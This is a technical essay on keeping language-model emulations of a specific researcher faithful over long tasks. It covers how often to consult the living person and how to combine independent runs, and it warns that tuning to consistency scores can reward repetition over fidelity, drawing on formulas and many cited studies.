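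A builder could adapt the test proposed for re-inserted excerpts by running two copies of an emulation, steering only one, and repeating the persona prompt at the same points in both. If the prompt were not repeated, the steered copy might do better only because the effect of steering lasts longer than that of a prompt the builder could easily have repeated.

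## Consulting the living person at intervals

A builder can ask the person being emulated instead of relying on existing material. This brings in new evidence, such as a view the person formed last week, but it takes up time that the emulation was supposed to save.

A builder can use the person's answer to correct a decision, update the persona material or measure drift. Suppose an emulated researcher is about to drop an experiment, and the real researcher says to keep it. Correcting the decision saves that experiment. Adding the answer to the persona material, with the reason and the date, may also improve later decisions. Recording the disagreement helps the builder estimate how far the emulation has drifted.

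To correct the emulation's decisions, a builder should ask the person about cases where the emulation is likely to be wrong and a mistake would be serious. To measure drift, the builder needs a random sample of the emulation's decisions, because a sample of hard ones would make it look worse than it is. A question also becomes useless for measurement once its answer is in the persona material. Measurement takes many questions. If the emulation matches the researcher on 14 of 20 random decisions, the 95 percent confidence interval for its agreement runs from about 48 to 85 percent.

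### A fixed interval

The simplest schedule is to consult the original after every *k* steps of work, where a step is one decision or task. Assume for now that drift grows steadily and that each consultation removes all of it. Let c be the cost of a consultation in minutes of the original's time. Let the expected loss from drift be a on the first step after a consultation, 2a on the next, and so on, so that a is how fast the loss per step grows. A cycle of k steps then costs

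c + a(1 + 2 + … + k) = c + a·k(k + 1)/2,

and the average cost per step is

c/k + a(k + 1)/2.

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. The average is lowest where its derivative is zero, −c/k² + a/2 = 0, which gives

k = √(2c/a).

If a consultation costs 30 minutes and the loss grows by 0.6 minutes per step, the best interval is √(60/0.6) = 10 steps:

| Steps between consultations | Consultation, minutes per step | Drift, minutes per step | Total |
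|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 24 percent. This helps because a is hard to estimate. The builder would need the original's answers at several distances from the last consultation, and would have to express the harm of each wrong decision in minutes.

Computer engineers use the same formula to decide how often to save a long computation's state. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) rederive the 1974 formula for the interval between saves, √(2·T_f·T_s), where T_s is the time a save takes and T_f is the average time between failures. If a save takes one second and failures happen once an hour on average, the computer should save about every 1.4 minutes.

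They also consider errors that take longer to detect than the time between saves, so that the latest saved copy already contains the error when it is found. The best interval is then slightly longer than the detection delay, and they recommend keeping more than one copy. An emulation can have the same problem. A researcher may notice at step 30 that a choice made at step 12 was wrong. Correcting the emulation does not repair the 18 steps of work that followed, so the builder needs a record from which to redo them. The interval formula does not include this loss because it counts each step's mistakes separately.

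### Early drift and partial correction

The formula can produce a bad schedule if drift sets in early and then levels off. Dongre and colleagues saw drift level off even when a user pushed models harder and harder to break their formatting rules, though these conversations lasted only eight turns. Suppose the loss grows by 2 minutes per step until it reaches 6. Because the formula is based on continued growth, it gives a consultation every five or six steps. But after a consultation, the next three steps lose 2, 4 and 6 minutes instead of 6 each, so each consultation takes 30 minutes of the researcher's time and saves only 6. It would be better to drop the schedule and consult the researcher only before decisions where a mistake would waste more than half an hour.

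A consultation may also remove only part of the drift. If it removes a share r of the accumulated loss, the rest carries over into the next cycle. After many cycles, the leftover loss s settles where s = (1 − r)(s + ak), or s = ak(1 − r)/r. Adding s to the average cost per step changes the best interval to

k = √( 2c·r / (a(2 − r)) ).

With r = 0.5 and the values in the table, the best interval drops from 10 steps to about 6, and the total loss rises from 6.3 to 10.7 minutes per step. Some errors may never come up in a consultation. They add the same loss at every interval, so they make the emulation worse but don't change the best interval.

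### Asking when there is a reason to

A trigger could replace the fixed schedule. According to *Value of Information in Feedback Control* (2018), Åström and Bernhardsson showed in 1999 that a controller does better if it takes measurements in response to events instead of at regular times. In *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017), Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues calculate the advantage for a random walk, which is equally likely to move in either direction. Evenly spaced corrections give three times the average squared error of the same number of corrections made only when the error reaches a threshold. The advantage can be smaller when the system can drift in many directions. With ten, the fixed schedule's error may be only 1.2 times as large.

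This advantage depends on observing the emulation's error, which is the difference between its answer and the person's. Nobody can observe that difference without asking the person, so any trigger has to rely on a substitute, such as the emulation's own uncertainty. If drift is steady, a trigger may not help anyway, because the error reaches the threshold at regular intervals.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested using a digital twin's uncertainty to decide when to consult the person. They used GPT-4o to build twins of 88 people who answer surveys for money. Each worker answered 25 background questions and three opinion surveys. After each survey, the twin predicted the worker's answers, and the next prompt included both sets of answers with an instruction to trust the worker's. The twin then faced 43 new questions. It answered for the worker when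 it gave its chosen answer a probability above 75 percent, and otherwise left the question to the worker.

The twins answered 51.1 percent of the questions alone, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. Their unused predictions for the questions they left to the workers were off by an average of 1.47, so their confidence helped identify the questions worth asking. But the team set the threshold by trial and did not compare the twins with a model that knew nothing about the workers. The experiment also illustrates why drift measurements need randomly chosen questions. The twins' average error over all questions was 1.22, but a builder who checked only the questions left to the workers would have estimated it at 1.47.

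Using low confidence to decide when to consult the person could fail just when the emulation has drifted. A model that has returned to its default persona may assign a high probability to that persona's answer. Disagreement between runs has the same weakness, because drifted runs can agree with one another.

### Asking before consequential steps

A builder can also require a consultation before any step that is expensive or hard to undo, however confident the emulation is. This works best if the model does not have to decide which steps those are. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which an assistant might act for a user, for example by deleting a file. In the main test, the model saw a proposed action and chose to take it, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In a second test, the model received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with tools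 to carry them out.

All ten models asked the user less often when they had to do the task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The reason for the drop is unclear because the tests differed in several ways, including that only the judging test showed the proposed action. But when a written rule settled whether to ask, the three models tested made the right choice at least 97 percent of the time. Someone who wants an emulated researcher to check with the living person before it rejects a paper or commits a budget should therefore write that rule down.

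A stricter approach is to make asking part of the procedure. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark about users whose preferences change, one prompt requires the agent to state at every step whether it is unsure of a relevant preference. If it is, it must ask the user a question and do nothing else in that step. This still relies on the model to notice its own uncertainty, so a safer design could use software to block certain actions until the original has replied. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to share work with AI agents, suggests letting users choose such approval points.

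### Imitation with an expert on call

Consulting the person being copied has a longer history in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that has only seen recordings of the expert may make a small mistake, end up in a situation the expert never got into, and make more mistakes there. If its error rate is ε per action in the expert's situations, the bound on its error over a task of T steps grows with T²ε instead of Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

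DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with this by letting the program act, asking the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and training the program on the answers. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) notes that DAgger is popular in robotics but often needs a great many answers from the expert.

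An emulated researcher can have the same problem. The researcher's papers describe decisions in situations the researcher reached, but after a hundred steps of work the emulation may be in a situation the researcher would never have gotten into. A consultation should therefore present the emulation's current situation, including any awkward results of its earlier choices.

DAgger's guarantees also assume that the program can start over in an identical environment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop that assumption, which suits a research project that happens only once. Their imitator works as follows:

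1. Start with a list of possible models of the expert, whom they call the demonstrator. Each model gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight. The weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
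4. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
5. Take each action with that lowest probability. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose two models of a researcher remain. One gives a 90 percent chance that she accepts a proposal and 10 percent that she rejects it, and the other gives 60 and 40 percent. The lowest probabilities are 60 percent for accepting and 10 percent for rejecting, which add up to 70 percent, so the imitator asks the researcher the remaining 30 percent of the time. If one model were certain she would accept and the other certain she would reject, the imitator would always ask.

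In a simulated example, the demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the imitator had about half a million models of her. It consulted her an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Most steps needed no recommendation, and it consulted her on about 4 percent of those that did. In 20 repetitions, no client noticed enough of a difference to quit.

### The bound and its assumption

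Let θₜ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, |A| the number of possible actions and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), summed over all t from 0,

where E is the expected value. Because the sum is finite, questions must become rarer over time, although they need not ever stop. For example, the bound would allow a probability of 1/√t at step t, which means about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

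The bound is far too loose to use for planning. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is about 4.8 trillion. Since θₜ³ is never more than 1, the imitator could consult the person at each of its first 4.8 trillion steps without exceeding the bound. A larger α would lower the bound but make the imitator more likely to discard the true model. The probability of never discarding it is at least 1 − α/w, or 90 percent with these numbers.

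Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit, as long as the true model stays among those kept. This result makes the method attractive for safety, and it holds even if the imitator starts with no data about the demonstrator.

All of this assumes that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list. In the travel agency this was true by design. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a close approximation might be enough, but they do not prove it.

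A language model does not obviously meet the assumption. The usual emulation is one model with one persona prompt, not a weighted list of candidates. A builder could make a list from different prompts or fine-tuned copies, but there is no reason to expect any of them to give the researcher's exact probabilities for every decision. The candidates would also share the underlying model's tendencies. If they all wrongly give the default persona's answer a high probability, even the lowest of those probabilities is high, so the imitator gives that answer without asking the researcher. A similar problem arises when the researcher changes their mind, because the list would have to include a model whose answers change in the same way.

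### Where the questions go

Sekhari and colleagues give a bound on the number of questions itself. Their program keeps track of which models fit the expert's answers so far. It asks when its preferred option leads the next-best one by so little that those models could plausibly reverse the order. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most

T_ε + Reg · d / ε²,

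for whatever value of ε makes this smallest. Reg measures how much worse the program's predictions are than those of the best model in its class, added up over time. The eluder dimension, d, measures roughly how many questions can still bring surprises after the answers to earlier ones. T_ε is the number of questions on which the expert's margin, the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two likeliest answers, is ε or less. An expert who would fund a project 55 percent of the time and reject it 45 percent of the time has a margin of 0.10.

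The first term means that the program may have to ask about all of the expert's close calls, even though the expert's answers are least reliable there. For a researcher, these would be the questions they often answer differently when retested. A builder who can consult the researcher only a few times might skip these questions, since either answer would be a fair imitation, and ask instead about questions on which the researcher has a firm opinion that the emulation gets wrong.

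This result also assumes that the true expert belongs to the class of models, and d may be enormous for a class as flexible as large neural networks. Another result in the paper is a stronger reason to consult the person at all. When the expert's behaviour is noisy, learning only from recordings, such as a corpus of papers, can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

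### Drafts that sway the answer

The theory assumes that the expert's answer is what the expert would have done anyway. But a busy researcher may prefer to read the emulation's draft decision and approve it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this kind of review changes people's answers. In their experiment, 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and only some of them saw labels suggested by a language model.

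Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87 percent, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but its accuracy measured against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Annotators also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions.

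These annotators were judging strangers' conversations, and a researcher might be harder to sway on a subject they know well. But people can also change their answers about their own lives. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to decide whether to give them cardiopulmonary resuscitation if they became too ill to choose. In each of five scenarios, they chose for themselves, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and then said whether they agreed with it.

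People agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent, the figure Sim and colleagues highlight. But the agent had matched their original choice in only 56 of those cases. In the other nine, people accepted the opposite of what they had just chosen. Sim and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning as a possible "reflective mirror". It may have helped people see what they wanted, or it may have persuaded them to change their minds, and the experiment can't show which.

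If the researcher being emulated tends to approve whatever draft they see, consulting them could become another way of rewarding consistency. The emulation would appear more faithful than it is, and its own opinions would accumulate in the persona material with the researcher's approval attached.

The remedy is to get the researcher's answer first. In the study by Chan and colleagues, workers saw a twin's prediction only after answering the question themselves. In *HumanLM* (2026), participants write their own reply to a post before comparing it with three simulated ones. A builder could record the researcher's unprompted answer, then show the emulation's answer with its reasons and allow a revision. The unprompted answer is the one to measure fidelity against. The revised answer may be better for the decision itself. Asking again a few weeks later, without the emulation's answer in view,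 would show whether the revision lasted.

### Time, changes of mind and unfamiliar work

If the emulation consults the researcher for half an hour every ten steps, a 200-step project takes ten hours of the researcher's time. The emulation should not use that time to ask for facts it can find elsewhere. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for assistants between missing facts, such as an order number, and choices only the user can make, such as a colour.

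The form of the question also matters. When a model in the study by Pochampally stopped to ask a question, the experimenter always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model went ahead 97.5 percent of the time after a simple request for permission, but only 33.3 percent of the time after a question about timing, since the reply didn't give a time. An emulation that offers two research plans and gets a hurried "yes" has likewise used a consultation without learning which plan the person prefers.

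People's views can shift even within one session. In the resuscitation study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference between scenarios. When a researcher's new answer contradicts an old one, it may reflect a real change of mind or just the variation that retest agreement measures. After recording the new answer, the builder can show the researcher both and ask which should stand. Otherwise the persona material may contain two contradictory statements with no indication of which to follow.

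Consulting the researcher is harder when the emulation's work has moved far from the researcher's own. If asked about a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, the researcher may guess. An emulation that reproduced the guess would be faithful, but its user probably wants to know what the researcher would conclude after a week of reading. Even on more familiar subjects, people may need details that a short question leaves out. One participant in the resuscitation study wanted to know what kind of stroke the scenario meant before deciding. A longer briefing would help, but if the emulation writes it, the briefing can sway the researcher much as a draft does.

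Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to several experts, each reliable on different questions, as when one chess player is strong in openings and another in endgames. A builder could similarly send questions outside the researcher's field to a colleague who knows it. This might well improve the decisions, but the builder should keep the colleague's answers out of the researcher's persona material and any measure of fidelity to the researcher.

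## Combining independent runs

Asking the original person takes up their time, while running the emulation again uses only computing. A builder can start ten fresh runs, ask each the same question and combine the answers. For a numerical judgment, such as a proposal's chance of success, the builder can take the average, or the median if one run might be far off. For a choice between options, the builder can take the most common answer. The builder can also select a single answer by using a judge model, running a test or asking the original person.

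Combining runs helps most when they make different mistakes. Each run needs its own context and notes, because runs that share a notebook also share any drift that gets into it. Random sampling makes the answers vary, but runs with separate contexts usually have the same weights and persona prompt, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Rewording the persona prompt, giving each run different excerpts from the original's writings or using several base models should make the answers vary more.

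### The error of an average

The formula given earlier for the average of n runs, b² + σ²/n, assumes that the runs share only the systematic error b. But they may also tend to miss the same questions in the same direction. Let σ² be the variance of what remains of a run's error after subtracting b, and let ρ be the correlation between two runs' remainders. Only the second term of the formula changes, because the variance of the average now adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

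[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ).

The expected squared error is therefore

b² + σ²( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ).

With b = 1.2, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the results are:

| Number of runs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.75 |
| No limit | 1.74 |

Extra runs can remove only σ²(1 − ρ), or 0.70 of the original 2.44, and the first ten runs remove most of that. The remaining b² + ρσ², which includes the shared pull toward the default persona, stays the same no matter how many runs are combined.

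A few answers from the original can reduce the error more than extra runs can. If the original answers 20 of the questions, the builder can estimate the bias b from the average difference between the emulation's answers and the original's, then subtract it from the emulation's later answers. The estimate has a variance of σ²/20, so a single corrected run has an expected squared error of about 1.05, compared with 1.74 for unlimited uncorrected runs. This works only if the bias is similar on new questions.

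### Starting again from a saved beginning

Bias can also grow during a run, so restarting can help anchor the emulation. The builder saves the context while the emulation still behaves as intended, for example after the persona prompt and a few exchanges that the real person has approved. Each new task starts from a copy of that context, so a hundred rounds of work might be split into ten runs of ten rounds.

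Suppose b is 0.4 near the beginning and 1.2 after a hundred rounds, with σ and ρ as before. One fresh run has an expected squared error of 0.4² + 1 = 1.16, which is lower than the error from averaging any number of drifted runs. Averaging ten fresh runs lowers the error to 0.53.

A restart restores the emulation's starting state, including any mistakes in the saved material, and discards what the run has learned about the project. The builder can pass on a summary, but if a drifted run writes it, the next run may copy that run's decisions and voice. It is safer to pass on data and results than opinions. Restarts also do little against drift that sets in at once, as it did after a single step in one of the models *ContextEcho* tested.

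### Where long conversations end up

If every long run drifted in its own direction, averaging would remove most of the drift. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics, and repeated this with several models. They converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so that the vectors didn't just reflect the subject of the debate.

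Different models' conversations began close together and moved apart over the turns, each model toward its own region. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations ended in similar places. They also found model-specific regions in neutral discussions, where the copies had no side to defend. Grok 4.1 settled on a fairly supportive view of the proposals in these discussions, and Claude Haiku on a more negative one. Averaging a hundred such conversations with Grok would mostly give a more precise estimate of Grok's own view.

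The regions overlap more than Ko and Geiping suggest. Their separation score is the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's endpoints. They interpret scores above 1 as separation. However, that distance includes the spread of both groups, so the score can never be below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that, between 1.50 and 1.84, while Gemini Flash scored 4.08. The repeated debates are better evidence that the drift comes largely from the model, though the models were not emulating anyone.

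The study gives some support to short restarts, since the separation was gradual and the early turns stayed closer to the common opening. It also gives a reason to keep runs apart, because when two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each model debated itself. A builder who wants the runs to discuss a question should collect their separate answers first.

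### How much repeated runs differ

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured the random part directly. They gave language models profiles of real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. For 1,000 of the profiles, GPT-5-mini answered the same 15 questions in three separate runs. Differences between runs made up only 17.5 percent of the variance in its answers, and all three answers were identical 57.9 percent of the time.

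The model's answers correlated at 0.259 with those of the matching respondents. Averaging away all the random variation would raise this to about 0.259/√0.825, or 0.285. A regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.436 from the same profile information. As Suchecki and Florès put it, averaging gives a more stable estimate of the model's response but does not recover what is missing about the person.

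*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging 10 to 20 runs when a digital twin has to answer yes or no. It also suggests using the probability the model assigns to "yes" as a shortcut. If the model answers without reasoning first, this probability is the share of yes answers that a very large number of runs would give. In two experiments, on organ donation and green energy, these probabilities had correlations of 0.13 and 0.37 with participants' choices, only slightly higher than the 0.11 and 0.36 for yes-or-no predictions.

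Chance plays a larger role in research tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents examined data to decide whether financial returns were predictable. For three stronger models, all three runs on the same data reached the same conclusion in 70 to 85 percent of cases. Differences between runs accounted for 26 to 46 percent of the variance in a single decision. The correct conclusion was the same for every sample in a given condition, so the other 54 to 74 percent was error shared by runs on the same data. Some of that error probably came from samples that happened to be misleading. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on only 15 to 45 percent of samples, and averaging runs would help a model like that more.

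### Distortions that models share

Using several base models might cancel biases that one model repeats in every run. However, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants with six models and found many of the same distortions across them. In one task, the best strategy is to always bet on the likelier outcome. All the models chose it, compared with 30 percent of the participants. Another task tests whether seeing a high or low number influences people's guesses of how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92 percent of the time, so there was hardly any influence to measure.

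On the vaccine question described earlier, about 45 percent of people refused. The five models with reported figures had refusal rates of 0.2, 0.2, 1.3, 5.3 and 9.4 percent. Averaging these with equal weight gives about 3 percent, far below the rate among people.

In every task, the twins' answers also tended to be too high for people who answered low and too low for people who answered high. This is weaker evidence of a shared distortion, because almost any imperfect prediction that varies less than the truth shows the same pattern. Some models were also less distorted than others. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects found in the participants, while the others reproduced 5 to 7, so choosing a better model may help more than adding runs of a worse one.

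In a further test on personality questionnaires, Zhang and Ma used some of the participants' real answers to correct the twins' average error on each question. This removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly improved the correlations between individual people and their twins, so it did little to capture what is particular to each person.

Those particulars are mostly stable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used the retests in Twin-2K-500 to separate lasting differences between people from noise, and found that 61.2 percent of the variance in how people differed from the average answer persisted about four weeks later. Most of this was reactions to particular questions, such as liking one policy and disliking another, and the twins captured only about a tenth of that part. Predicting the average human answer for everyone scored 75.56 out of 100 for accuracy,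 compared with 72.65 for the twins. Changing the model, the prompt or the amount of randomness did not recover most of what was missing, so a mixture of these versions would probably miss much of it too.

### How many answers a panel is worth

Correlated errors make a panel of models worth fewer answers than it contains. For n answers with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

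n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from a forecasting website. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Applying the formula to their results gives:

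| Task | Models | Error correlation | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence follows | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Forecasts of events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Trading signals | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The forecasting figure overstates how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everybody produces the same error in every forecast. But all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share.

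In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. A builder may do better by finding the single model that best matches the original, though that also requires the original's answers.

Choosing unrelated models helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, make more similar errors. So do more accurate models, which a builder would want to use. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates that if models from different families are each right 80 percent of the time, a vote among even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong 4 to 18 percent of the time, or 21 to 90 percent as often as a single model.

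How much averaging helps also depends on the question. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models' ratings of answers in Indian languages with human ratings. On whether an answer met the requirements of the task, one model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.49 with the average of two people's ratings. They extrapolated that an unlimited panel of models would reach about 0.64, better than a third person's 0.55. On the more subjective question of whether the language was acceptable, one model reached 0.25, and an unlimited panel, with no random error left, would reach 0.40, still slightly below the third person's 0.43. Judging which research problem deserves a year's work is probably more like the subjective question.

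### A view that four runs in ten express

Suppose the original thinks a popular research method is a dead end. Few people agree, and neither does the default persona. The emulation expresses the original's view in 40 percent of its runs and defends the method in the rest. A majority vote of 11 runs then matches the original only 25 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 2 percent. Voting makes the emulation more consistent, but it usually loses the unusual view that made the emulation worth consulting.

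*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same problem on hard science questions. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only strengthen the vote for it. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) links voting in simulated surveys to results that exaggerate the dominant opinion and leave some answer options with no support.

Taking the median or the average of the answers can also lose a rare view. Suppose four runs rate the method 2 out of 10 and six rate it 8. The median is 8, which discards the rare view just as the vote does. The average is 5.6, a lukewarm rating that matches neither the original's opinion nor any run's answer. Choosing the most common single answer could preserve the rare view if the six opposing runs gave several different answers, but runs that revert to the same default persona are unlikely to split like that.

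Selecting one run's answer can preserve a rare view if something identifies it as the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent and the best single model on 90.5 percent. Always siding with the minority would not help. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined 686 questions on which three AI agents split two to one, and the outvoted agent was right on only 175. A judge model may also have the same blind spots as the runs, and only the original person can confirm an answer about their own opinion.

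If the default persona never expresses the view and the emulation expresses it in four runs out of ten, the persona material has probably moved the emulation toward it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found such a shift on a question about environmental priorities. Without a persona, the model chose one option every time. With full personas of Korean citizens, it chose that option 90 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent of people in the survey. The personas brought the answers closer to the survey result, but the majority answer stayed the same. A builder could therefore look for answers that are more common with the persona than without it, though ten runs of each would be too few to rule out chance.

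### Disagreement as a warning

A builder can ask the original when the runs disagree, rather than combine their answers. This catches a rare view much more often than a majority vote does. If 40 percent of runs express the view, five runs will disagree 91 percent of the time, while a majority of the five will express it only 32 percent of the time. The original can then say which answer is right, which the disagreement alone doesn't show.

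Kohli's results show how many errors such a warning can catch with a panel of different models. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 percent of those. On the other 681, they were right about 63 percent of the time. Checking every split item would have caught about 90 percent of the panel's errors, but it would have required asking 681 questions. A builder with less of the original's time could check only the closest splits.

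Comparing runs of a single model is less likely to reveal a problem. When Suchecki and Florès asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 percent of the profiles, and all three runs agreed 88.2 percent of the time. A builder who treated agreement as a measure of confidence would trust these answers, although they hardly distinguish one person from another.

Drift weakens the warning further. If the share of runs that express the original's view falls from 40 to 5 percent, five runs will disagree only 23 percent of the time. The builder should therefore start the runs used for the warning from the saved beginning, before drift has made the view rarer, and compare their answers with the long-running emulation's.

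## Tuning anchors to consistency scores

Every anchor has settings to choose, such as how often to re-insert the persona text, how many passages to retrieve, how strongly to steer and how many runs to combine. A builder usually tries several values and keeps the one with the best score. If the score measures consistency, the builder can end up choosing values that make the emulation repeat itself while its answers move away from the real person's.

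Voting is an example. Suppose again that an emulation expresses the original's unusual view in 40 percent of its runs and the opposite view in the rest. The builder takes a majority vote among several runs, then repeats the whole vote with new runs:

| Runs in each vote | The two votes agree | A vote matches the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% |
| 11 | 63% | 25% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% |

Someone who chose the number of runs by consistency would pick 101 and almost never hear the original's view.

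### Distance from the first answer

A common score compares an emulation's later answers with its first ones. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use it to test a system that generates conversations between a simulated client and another model. They ask the client three questions: which values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. The client answers before the conversation and again at set points during it, in separate calls that leave the conversation unchanged. For each question, the drift at turn t is

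Drift(t) = 1 − cos( E(A₀), E(Aₜ) ),

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the later one and E is an embedding model. The score runs from 0 to 2, and it is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

An emulation that repeats its first answer word for word therefore has zero measured drift, even if the original person would disagree with that answer. A builder could also reach zero by accident if the anchor contains stock answers to the three questions, because the emulation can keep giving those answers while everything else it does changes.

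The formula would also tend to count contradictions as less drift than restatements. In Yadav's tests, statements that contradicted a stored fact were on average slightly more similar to it than restatements were. An emulation that reversed its advice in nearly the same words could therefore score as more consistent than one that gave the same advice in new words.

Luo and Laban used the score to test whether it helped to label each model's own messages "SELF" and the other's "PARTNER" in the conversation it receives. The labels lowered drift by only 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. Human readers provided stronger evidence, finding that one model had slipped into the other's role in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the ordinary format and in none with the new labels. A judge model still reported the problem in 3 to 24 percent of the conversations with the new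 labels. A builder who kept adjusting the system until the judge stopped reporting the problem would have been fixing a fault that human readers couldn't find.

### Agreement with a text

Another kind of score measures whether each reply fits the persona description. An emulation can most easily score well by restating the description or committing to nothing. For example, if the researcher is described as caring about evidence, the emulation can answer every funding proposal with "I'd want to see more evidence first." This reply is always consistent with the description, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund the project.

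Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, found a way to penalise evasion. They question a persona for 50 turns, with many of the questions building on earlier answers. Let s be the share of turns with a substantive reply, and n the share of later replies that contradict nothing the persona has said before. Internal consistency is then the harmonic mean

2sn / (s + n).

A persona that answers 5 of the 50 questions and never contradicts itself scores 2 · 0.1 · 1 / 1.1, or 0.18. It would get a perfect score if only contradictions counted. But a persona that invents an answer and repeats it consistently can still score 1.

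Descriptions of style have a similar weakness, because a model can follow them and still sound unnatural. *Back in Style* (2026) reports that models turned politeness into a repetitive "Thank you so much!" and hesitancy into a predictable "um" at the start of a sentence.

Word overlap compares the emulation's text with something the person wrote. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose a researcher's verdict is "I would not fund this project because the controls are weak." One emulation reverses the verdict, writing "I would fund this project because the controls are strong," and scores 86 percent because it shares nine words with the original. Another agrees with the researcher but scores only 10 percent because it writes, "No, the comparison group is too poor to learn anything." On a larger scale, fine-tuning on everybody's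 papers raised word overlap but lowered the scores for researchers' ways of thinking.

A judge model can recognise agreement between answers that are worded differently, but a caricature can also score well, like the steered emulation that objected to the benchmark in all 20 proposals. The judge can't identify which of those objections the researcher would have made.

### Training on a consistency reward

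Choosing settings is a mild form of optimisation. Abdulhai and colleagues went further and trained Llama 3.1 8B for consistency with reinforcement learning, which assigns a reward to each reply a model generates and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The model played patients, students and chat partners in conversations of up to 60 turns.

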